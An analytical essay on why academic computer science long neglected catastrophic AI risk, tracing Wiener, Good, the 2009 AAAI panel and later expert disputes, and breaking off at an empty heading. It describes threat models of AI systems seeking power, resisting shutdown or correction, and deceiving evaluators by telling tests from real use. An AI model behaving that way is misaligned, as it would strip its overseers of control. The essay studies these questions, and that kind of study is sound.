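# Why academic computer science long neglected catastrophic AI risk, and what changed after 2022

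## The question, and two ideas from the sociology of science

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future, whether by accident, through misuse or because AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The idea is nearly as old as the field. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could improve their own intelligence, and from around 2000 a few writers, most of them outside computer science departments, worked out at length how such machines could escape human control. University computer scientists published very little about the danger in those decades, while they were building the technology. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the danger explicitly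 and at length. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists, legislators and academic computer scientists soon took up the subject.

Why academic computer science took so long to study catastrophic AI risk is disputed. Perhaps universities rewarded other work, and researchers had a reputation to protect. Or perhaps researchers found the argument speculative, since it concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, and sensibly spent their time elsewhere. A field neglects a question when it does little research on it relative to the importance that its own members give it, which need not imply fault. Computer science seems to fit this definition. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, in which 48 per cent said society should give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and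 12 per cent said less. Asked about machines that outperform people at every task, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The question about priorities covered AI risks of every kind, so the 48 per cent were not all thinking of extinction.

### The catastrophe argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to disaster. The first is accidents and misuse, such as AI giving more people the knowledge to make biological or chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could also propose thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. The second, which dominates the literature, is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026,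 defines this as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. People might hand over control gradually, or the systems might actively undermine it.

The argument for loss of control starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. A capable machine with a badly specified goal would likewise pursue the goal as specified. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so the system has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or correct it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If the system is also far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weak points in other systems, people may be unable to stop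 it. One way it could become that capable is the process Good described, in which each round of self-improvement makes the next easier. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a plainer version of the worry. It rests on the claims that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. People often support this with a comparison to chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no hand in human evolution, whereas people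 will control much of the process that produces AI. These objections still leave a difference between AI and other technological accidents. AI agents could work against the people trying to contain them, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is only hard to clean up.

Carlsmith then turns the worry into six premises about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
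2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

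Each premise gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and the product of the six is the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith arrived at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised the figure to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. This arithmetic explains much of the disagreement about the risk. Someone who gives every premise a 60 per cent chance ends up just under 5 per cent, and so can think each step more likely than not and still expect no catastrophe. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for five premises but thinks the other is ten times less likely ends up with half a per cent. Carlsmith warns that the probabilities are subjective, that the claims are imprecise and that multi-step arguments can easily mislead. Premise 3 concerns what the field calls alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is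 the premise that computer scientists might have been expected to address.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice, in speeches, reviews and reports to government. Boundary-work is what scientists say and do to mark some claims, people or methods as science and others as outside it. It matters because jobs, money and public trust go to people whose work is accepted as science.

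Gieryn, a sociologist, found that scientists do boundary-work for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into territory that another profession holds. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, described science as empirical when competing with clergymen and as theoretical when competing with engineers. The second is to protect their autonomy by blaming people outside science for bad consequences. In 1982, when the US government wanted to restrict scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet military, a National Academy of Sciences panel replied that the leaks came mainly from equipment sales and espionage, and hardly at all from university research. The third is to exclude rivals who also call themselves scientists, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Gieryn called this monopolisation in his 1983 paper and expulsion in his book *Cultural Boundaries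 of Science* (1999).

The example of expulsion is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that an expert could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a scientist until at least 1820. His opponents, chiefly the medical school's anatomists and the philosopher William Hamilton, complained that phrenologists' religious and political ambitions spoiled their objectivity, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to the general public instead of to people competent to judge. When Hamilton's measurements of the cerebellum contradicted one of the theories, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an exact one. When Hamilton challenged him to name a single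 practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology, Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and invoked Galileo.

Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Some phrenological ideas did enter the respectable science of physiological psychology, but the phrenologists themselves remained outside it.

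Critics of the catastrophe argument have made versions of all three complaints, and its advocates have made versions of Combe's replies. This similarity doesn't show that the advocates are right. Phrenology was false, and the complaint that it dodged its tests was a good one. People can expel a rival for reasons of status and still be correct about the rival's theory, so evidence of boundary-work doesn't show whether the excluded claim is true. Boundary-work doesn't imply dishonesty either. Gieryn says that nobody can charge Tyndall, the anatomists or the academy's panel with "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, and professional interest guides which of these true descriptions a scientist chooses.

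Gieryn adds that specialties within science use the same style against one another. AI safety, the research that grew largely out of concern about loss of control, does this too. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many people in the field would agree that it covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but they often speak and act as though some of that research lies outside it.

### Undone science

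A field can also neglect a question without ever arguing about it. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that social movements or civil society organisations call worthwhile but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They build on work by their co-author, the sociologist David Hess, who argues that because research is expensive and elites set the priorities of public and private funders, knowledge tends to grow where it suits those elites' assumptions and interests. Hess calls this only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree and some research costs little. But people who complete undone science may find their results stigmatised and their own standing damaged. Hess's later review, *Undone science and social movements* (2015), classes undone science as a known unknown, meaning a gap that somebody has already identified.

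One case in the 2010 paper concerns people who live beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. They suspected that emissions were making them ill but found little research on the question. From the mid-1990s activists gave them "buckets", cheap devices that capture a sample of air over a few minutes, for instance while a plant is flaring off gas. Regulators sampled for twenty-four hours every sixth day to describe air quality in general, and Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. The activists had their samples analysed by the same federally approved laboratory method that the regulators used, which gave the results some credibility, and in the town of Norco their findings led Shell to start its own monitoring programme. But when activists announced that benzene near one refinery stood at "29 times the legal limit", experts dismissed the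 comparison, because a reading taken over minutes does not show the long-term average. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages, so the residents' question of whether short peaks damage health stayed unanswered.

To call research undone is to say that some group wants it. Whether anyone should do it is a separate question, which depends on what the research would cost, what it could find out and what other work it would displace. Frickel and colleagues point out that a movement may see a gap worth filling where established researchers see "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge that is dangerous or not worth pursuing. They also describe research that is undoable. In a dispute over chlorine compounds, critics of the chemical industry argued that regulators could never test tens of thousands of substances one at a time, however much money they had. Many computer scientists thought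 that research on controlling superhuman machines was undoable too.

The group that called this research undone also looks unlike the residents of Norco. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who traced much of the AI safety community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They found a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, an influence on policy out of proportion to its size, and a risk that its members all think alike. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, can say with some justification that theirs is the undone science. Hess's account of challengers facing an elite does not determine which of these groups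 is the challenger and which is the elite.

### What a career in computer science rewards

Most sciences publish in journals, but computer scientists present their main results at conferences. The big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each take place once a year, with a fixed deadline for papers and decisions some months later. Research groups plan around those dates and favour projects that can yield a result between one deadline and the next. Reviewers want something new and evidence that it works, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a task that everyone in the subfield shares. Through much of the 2010s, for example, vision researchers compared error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

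Researchers build their careers on papers at these meetings. An assistant professor in the United States typically has about six years to build a record for tenure, and needs grants in the meantime to pay doctoral students. Panels of other researchers judge the grant applications, and they more readily back a three-year project with foreseeable results than one about machines that may arrive in forty years. During the 2010s, higher pay and far more computing power at technology companies also drew many researchers away from universities, mostly to make AI systems more capable.

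Catastrophic risk suited none of these arrangements. The machines did not yet exist, so nobody could experiment on them or report a score, and few reviewers knew the subject. When *AI Development for the Public Interest* surveyed the field in 2021, AI safety had regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI but no independent conference. Hiring committees give workshop papers much less weight than papers in the main programme. Computer scientists also had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 appeal from the ACM Future of Computing Academy, which compared computing to a medical profession that publishes the benefits of treatments and ignores the side effects. The academy wanted reviewers to require papers to discuss both benefits and harms.

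These rules keep out weak work as well as unfashionable work. A demand for measurable results obstructs someone with a bad idea as much as someone with an important question and no data. Catastrophic risk fared poorly under these rules, as one would expect whether the field was ignoring a danger or filtering out speculation.

### Competing explanations and their predictions

The incentive explanation is that researchers avoided the subject mainly because the reward system of papers, grants, jobs and tenure did not favor it. Critch and Krueger give a version of this. They argue that human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher, and they quote a 2007 observation that someone who invests in reducing the risk of extinction sees no perceptible benefit from it. They add that researchers often justify relevant work by a smaller,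 more concrete problem. If so, a count of papers about extinction will miss some of this work.

If incentives were the cause, there should be a gap between what researchers believe and what they work on. Those who think the danger is serious should be publishing on other topics, and should switch to it when grants and conferences appear, without first changing their minds. Tenured professors, who risk less, should switch before their junior colleagues. The 2016 survey shows roughly this kind of gap. A more recent survey points the other way, suggesting that researchers may not hold the belief that incentives would have to suppress. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and it answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not".

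The identity explanation is that researchers rejected the subject to protect their field's standing and their own sense of doing good. AI had been through "winters", when funding and interest fell after a period of excitement, and talk of superhuman machines sounded like that earlier excitement and like films. Critch and Krueger note that human extinction by AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational press coverage put some academics off. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has explained his own late change of mind partly in such terms.

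This explanation implies that reactions depend on who speaks. The same argument should be ridiculed when an outsider makes it and get a hearing when a prize-winning insider does, and critics should spend more effort on credentials than on premises. Such a pattern would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a sensible listener also gives more weight to an expert. The explanation can also be applied to people whose careers and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real, since they have an identity to protect too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort the sceptics' arguments into types of mistaken thinking, but even they decline to say whether any particular sceptic has a hidden motive.

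Sceptics mostly say they judged the evidence weak, the technology distant and the problem not yet workable. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman likened proposals for controlling superhuman AI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, thought the future was too uncertain for such worries to be useful and preferred clearly defined problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the enormous task of building a mind with a will of its own. Some people in AI safety partly agree. Rohin Shah, who works on alignment, argued in 2019 that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in fatal ones, and that researchers would learn from the small failures, as they had begun to do with unfair algorithms.

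Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a distant danger can still be urgent, because safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines, and that the comparison with airbags fails because AI is already in use. This is a good answer to the claim that the work could wait, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody could have done it well in 2015. The quality of the literature gives the second claim some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated.

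If judgement was the cause, opinion should move with evidence, even among people whose funding and status stay the same. Evidence has accumulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that can tell a test from real use, but finds it still insufficient to determine whether today's tendencies will grow into loss of control. Evidence, money and respectability all arrived within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so a change of mind in 2023 fits every explanation. Episodes from before 2022 distinguish the explanations better, as do comparisons with asteroid impact and pandemic disease, where scientists came to accept the danger and one can check whether funding followed.

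Proponents of the distraction critique object to the question itself. They argue that catastrophe arguments draw attention and money away from harms AI already causes, and that research on those harms is what has really been neglected. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that a focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, sees the catastrophe arguments as a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

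Swoboda and colleagues restate the critique as a causal argument and find the causal link unproven. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, and it may explain the talk as well. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. These are fair objections to the critics' evidence so far, but the critique can still be tested. If it is right, present harms have received fewer grants, papers, staff or hours of legislators' time than they otherwise would have. Growth in AI safety is not enough to show this, since the total may have grown too. Better evidence would be a company that pays for AI safety research while dismissing the people who deal with present harms. *AI safety on whose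 terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, described the major AI companies as doing roughly this, although ordinary cost-cutting could explain the dismissals.

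## The 2008–2009 panel of leading AI researchers on long-term risk

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, convened twenty-five prominent researchers to consider the long-term effects of AI, including the possibility that people would lose control of it. Work on that danger then brought almost no money or prestige, so the panel helps show what senior researchers thought before either arrived. The panel met after half a century of warnings and broken promises about AI.

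### Warnings from inside computing

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the leading scientific journal *Science*, he argued that a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because it may act faster than they can follow. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points and destroy the country, if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted. To avoid this King Midas problem, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

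Wiener's evidence included an IBM checkers program that learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop a will of their own, but it doesn't address Wiener's example of a bottle factory, which has no will and only follows an incomplete instruction. The modern argument for loss of control is also about subsidiary intentions, such as staying switched on.

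The dispute reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM experts said electronic brains were no threat. Samuel still rejected Wiener's warnings two decades later. In draft comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) praised an early, hopeful paper as level-headed and attributed the later warnings to "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

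I. J. Good warned about ultraintelligent machines in a paper about how to build one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) deals largely with how the brain might store memory and meaning, which Good thought a designer would need to know. Its famous passage, quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, describes a machine that designs better machines and so sets off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but did not explain how to make it docile.

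There were other warnings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1991 a Canadian AI society's magazine published *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, about how people could control a machine significantly more intelligent than any of them. These warnings were scattered over forty years, and no body of research grew out of them.

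### The AI winters

Grand claims about intelligent machines had meanwhile badly damaged the field. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, to survey the subject. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good. His survey appeared with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved in principle of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but saw little case for the work meant to connect them, chiefly building robots. He also suggested that robot-building was popular partly because of a public fascination that ran from *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction. British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

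John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had overlooked its main purpose, which was to study problem-solving in general, whether in brains or in machines. McCarthy admitted that some colleagues had published forecasts with specific dates and been wrong, and he wished that they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He himself lost a £250 bet on how good chess programs would be by 1978.

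Funding returned in the 1980s, mostly for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These programs were expensive to maintain, the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and research budgets shrank again.

Researchers could draw two lessons from these winters. The first, which fits the judgement explanation, was that every prediction of human-level machines had been wrong, so the next one deserved little weight. The second, which fits the identity explanation, was that sounding like science fiction had already hurt the field. Both lessons would lead a researcher to dismiss the catastrophe argument, which also assumes that very capable machines are possible.

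### The panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its members included Andrew Ng; Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a car that drove itself across the Mojave Desert; and Oren Etzioni, who polled AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016.

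The terms of reference on AAAI's website mention Good and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The panel was to respond to concerns about loss of control and report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". It did not include Vinge or anyone from the small groups then writing about AI catastrophe.

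The members divided into three subgroups: one on the pace of progress and on control, one on nearer-term disruption, and one on ethics and law. They talked by email and telephone for several months, and nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

David McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, took runaway self-improvement seriously. In "The Singularity", a 2009 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted a conversation in which McAllester said that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself, setting off a chain reaction of further improvements. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists,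 disagreed on the ground that people think in ways computers never can. ChatGPT reached McAllester's first milestone, easy conversation, in 2022.

Horvitz and Selman moderated a public briefing that July at IJCAI, a large international AI conference. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the chairs of the other two subgroups among the speakers but not McAllester, who may have been busy. Eleven days later, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

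### The interim report as boundary-work

In August the two chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They introduced control as a set of concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction. They complained that the public, novelists and futurists "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook more ordinary opportunities and problems. They associated hopes of utopia with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and traced fears of catastrophe to novels and films.

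All of this was true, and far more people had met the idea in films than in *Science*. But the panel had also reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, and the chairs could just as truthfully have said that mathematicians and computing pioneers had been raising the concern since the 1950s. They named neither Wiener nor Good. The scientists Gieryn studied also chose among true descriptions, and the chairs, like them, may have acted in good faith. A reader of the interim report would conclude that experts disagreed with everyone else, although the leader of the relevant subgroup thought a singularity was inevitable.

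The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They gave no vote, probability or number of dissenters. They also did not say which step of the argument the members rejected, for example whether they thought superhuman machines were impossible, centuries away or easy to control. Only the last of these reasons would make research on control unnecessary once such machines were near.

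The subgroup nevertheless suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Some panellists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which the chairs thought would help establish how likely one was. Reassuring the public was premature if that likelihood still needed technical study.

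The panel's members did agree that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verification means proving or checking that a system will stay within specified limits, and computer scientists had worked on it for decades, mostly for hardware and conventional software. People worried about losing control of AI would also want this work. The panel therefore supported some of the research that outsiders wanted, but rejected their reason for it.

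The subgroup on nearer-term problems was more willing to support research into a danger that had not yet materialised. Its members imagined malicious software that would learn about people over a long period and then act against them in secret. The chairs knew of no such attempt, yet the members wanted research on defences to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". They may have treated criminal software differently from a runaway machine because it was easier to study, since viruses and intrusion detection already existed and a researcher could build on them. That would support the judgement explanation. But malicious software was also a respectable subject that fiction had not discredited, which might also explain the difference.

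Gieryn's second purpose of boundary-work, protecting scientists' autonomy, fits the panel better than the expulsion of rivals. The members were not competing with futurists for university posts, but they did have research to defend. A few years later, in *Reflections and Framing*, a memo that set out topics for a new study of AI, Horvitz (2014) asked how anxiety about loss of control, which some considered "premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down important AI research. The wish to protect research is compatible with sound judgement, since researchers who think a fear is mistaken have an honest reason to stop it from doing damage. It also explains why the panel recommended outreach before anyone had written the rationale down.

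### The final report that did not appear

The chairs' interim report could not set out every argument, and they expected a final one to follow. Apparently none did, so the public never got a fuller account of the panel's reasons for comfort. When a book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report three years later, Horvitz and Selman (2012), in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, still wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued". The 2026 version of AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report and the slides from the July briefing.

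The reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He thought a breakthrough might come from ideas about the brain, and gave deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units, as an example. Vinge's reply was much milder. He agreed with the panel that work on collaboration between people and machines was important, but went further by calling this work and continued discussion of the subject the most important measures for a good outcome.

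The panel had a successor in the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz designed and Stanford University launched in 2014 to assess the field every five years or so. Horvitz listed loss of control among its eighteen suggested topics, but the first report, in 2016, covered eight areas of city life up to 2030, such as transport and health care. Two former panellists, Grosz and Stone, led the work. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the people who wrote the report deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

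Grosz and Stone supplied something like the missing rationale. They wrote that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, and that each application of AI takes years of specialised work. In their view, people who see a machine do one clever thing wrongly assume that it can do related ones. They concluded that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Their argument described the products of 2018 fairly well, but it depended on AI continuing to develop one application at a time. Within five years, a single language model could write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine.

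Without a final report, even the panel's findings are uncertain. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz 2015), a set of slides for a 2015 conference, lists among them the possibility of technical surprises, with deep learning as the example, and a need to better understand the control of system behaviour. The slides also mention differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control. The interim report contains nothing about deep learning and much less than the slides about disagreement. The chairs may have left these points out in 2009, or participants may have remembered the meeting by 2015 in light of later events.

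### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting of scientists about the dangers of their own work. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment that could have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after colleagues objected, and in 1974 a group he led asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to put off the riskiest experiments and resume most of the other work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Their statement was in print by June, and the US National Institutes of Health turned it into guidelines the next year. The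 feared accidents did not happen, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism. They hoped to produce a report as crisp as that of the biologists who had met there earlier, and they shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced an urgent problem and a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought any sense of urgency in 2009 came from non-experts.

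The distinction is fair, because in 1975 a laboratory could have done the dangerous experiment that year, and there were practical ways to contain it. Nobody in 2009 could build a self-improving machine, so a moratorium would have had nothing to stop. The comparison is some of the best support for the judgement explanation, because the biologists acted on a danger that was still hypothetical once it was close and they could do something about it. They also had more to lose from a pause than AI researchers had from a study, so self-interest alone would have led to the opposite behaviour. But the people who raised the alarm in 1975 did the experiments themselves, and nobody could dismiss Berg as a lay person. Because the two cases differ both in who was speaking and in how near the danger was, comparing them can't show whether judgement or the speakers' identity explains the different responses.

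### Selman's account of the change

In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel had favoured careful study without much urgency. Members felt that the warnings, which "came from outside AI", were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Selman said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

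Selman said the main cause was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had long developed methods for planning, reasoning and learning that assumed a machine would have information about its surroundings, but no system could supply it. Selman described even Thrun's desert car as "blind". Once deep learning gave systems usable sight and hearing, all of those older methods could use information from the real world. Selman added that the field had not predicted this. Deep learning's core ideas dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had given them up, but they succeeded when computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude.

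If members had been sceptical in 2009 because the technology was distant, this was the right kind of evidence to change their minds. It bears on the first of Carlsmith's premises, that very capable systems become possible, and hardly at all on whether such systems would seek power. Selman's recollection therefore favours the judgement explanation, and it suggests that the panel had judged the technology to be distant. But Selman was describing a change he was part of, and scientists like to think that evidence moved them. As he noted, technology companies were also investing in AI on a scale new to the field, which raised the standing of anyone who took its power seriously. A warning's origin outside the field is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it false. Selman listed that origin beside the charge of alarmism, which suggests that it did count against the warnings, as the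 identity explanation predicts.

Career incentives explain this episode least well. That explanation holds only if researchers privately believed in the danger but kept quiet to protect their careers. The panellists were established enough to speak freely, and most were sceptical of the danger when asked. McAllester was not sceptical and said so to a colleague, who reported it on a blog. Incentives may still explain what happened afterwards, since researchers gain very little from finishing a committee's report, and the chairs named no grant or conference for the verification research they wanted.

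By the time of Selman's talk, that research had a new justification. Selman found no agreement on what to do about human-level AI, and he thought restricting the underlying technology would be much harder than containing bacteria had been. He instead proposed safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate modules to monitor it, and recommended them to colleagues as "interesting research opportunities". The 2009 report had called for verification to minimise unexpected outcomes. Horvitz's 2014 memo stated openly that progress on verification would be relevant to the loss of control of intelligent machines.

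## Disputes over who counts as an expert, 2013 to the present

Members of the 2009 AAAI panel distrusted warnings about loss of control partly because they came from outside AI. That objection became harder to make in 2013, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began giving the same warning publicly. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, which some 1,200 universities used. He raised the danger on a panel at that year's IJCAI conference, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with physicists including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. His argument was a modern form of Wiener's King Midas problem.

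A few months later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the catastrophe argument. Bostrom argued that researchers should start on the problem long before anyone could build a superhuman machine, and said he was not claiming that a breakthrough was near. Bill Gates praised the book and the press covered it widely. Over the next decade, researchers, journalists and pollsters argued about whose opinion of it mattered.

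### How AI researchers received Russell and Bostrom

Many AI researchers dismissed *Superintelligence* as philosophy. Rejecting the book because Bostrom was a philosopher was boundary-work and did not address his argument. The objection to his method was stronger, because he reasoned from definitions and hypothetical cases rather than experiments. But nobody could experiment on superhuman machines in 2014, so researchers who insisted on experiments could only set the question aside.

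Russell was harder to exclude from the experts. David Krueger, who later co-wrote *ARCHES*, entered machine learning around this time, attracted by the success of deep learning. He recalls that colleagues dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach of programming machines with explicit rules and logic. The label fitted badly, since Russell had published a machine-learning paper with Andrew Ng in 2000 on how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. His warning also applied to any system that pursues a specified goal, including one that learns.

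If the identity explanation is right, Russell should have got a much better hearing than Bostrom, but among deep-learning researchers he apparently got only a slightly better one. These researchers may no longer have regarded him as an insider, but redrawing the group to fit each case makes the explanation very hard to test.

Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, argued from timing rather than credentials. He compared fear of superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. The comparison assumes that the danger, like a population, will grow slowly and visibly enough to leave time to respond. Bostrom and Russell doubted this because they thought a solution might take decades to find and a machine might improve too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Neither side had much evidence about how long either process would take.

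Krueger has also described conversations at conferences around 2016, when open mockery had become less common. Strangers would ask what he worked on, and he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would call this cool and name their own technical speciality. When he asked whether they worried about the danger, they usually said not really and went back to talking about their speciality. He felt that people were humouring him as they might humour a member of a cult.

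Krueger has been committed to working on the danger throughout his career, and he wrote this account about ten years after the events. People who had considered the argument and rejected it might have been just as polite. If he remembers the conversations correctly, though, they don't fit the identity explanation well, since nobody defended the field's honour. Nobody offered a judgement about the evidence either. The people he spoke to sound like specialists whose work gave them no reason to think about the question.

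### Rival lists of experts

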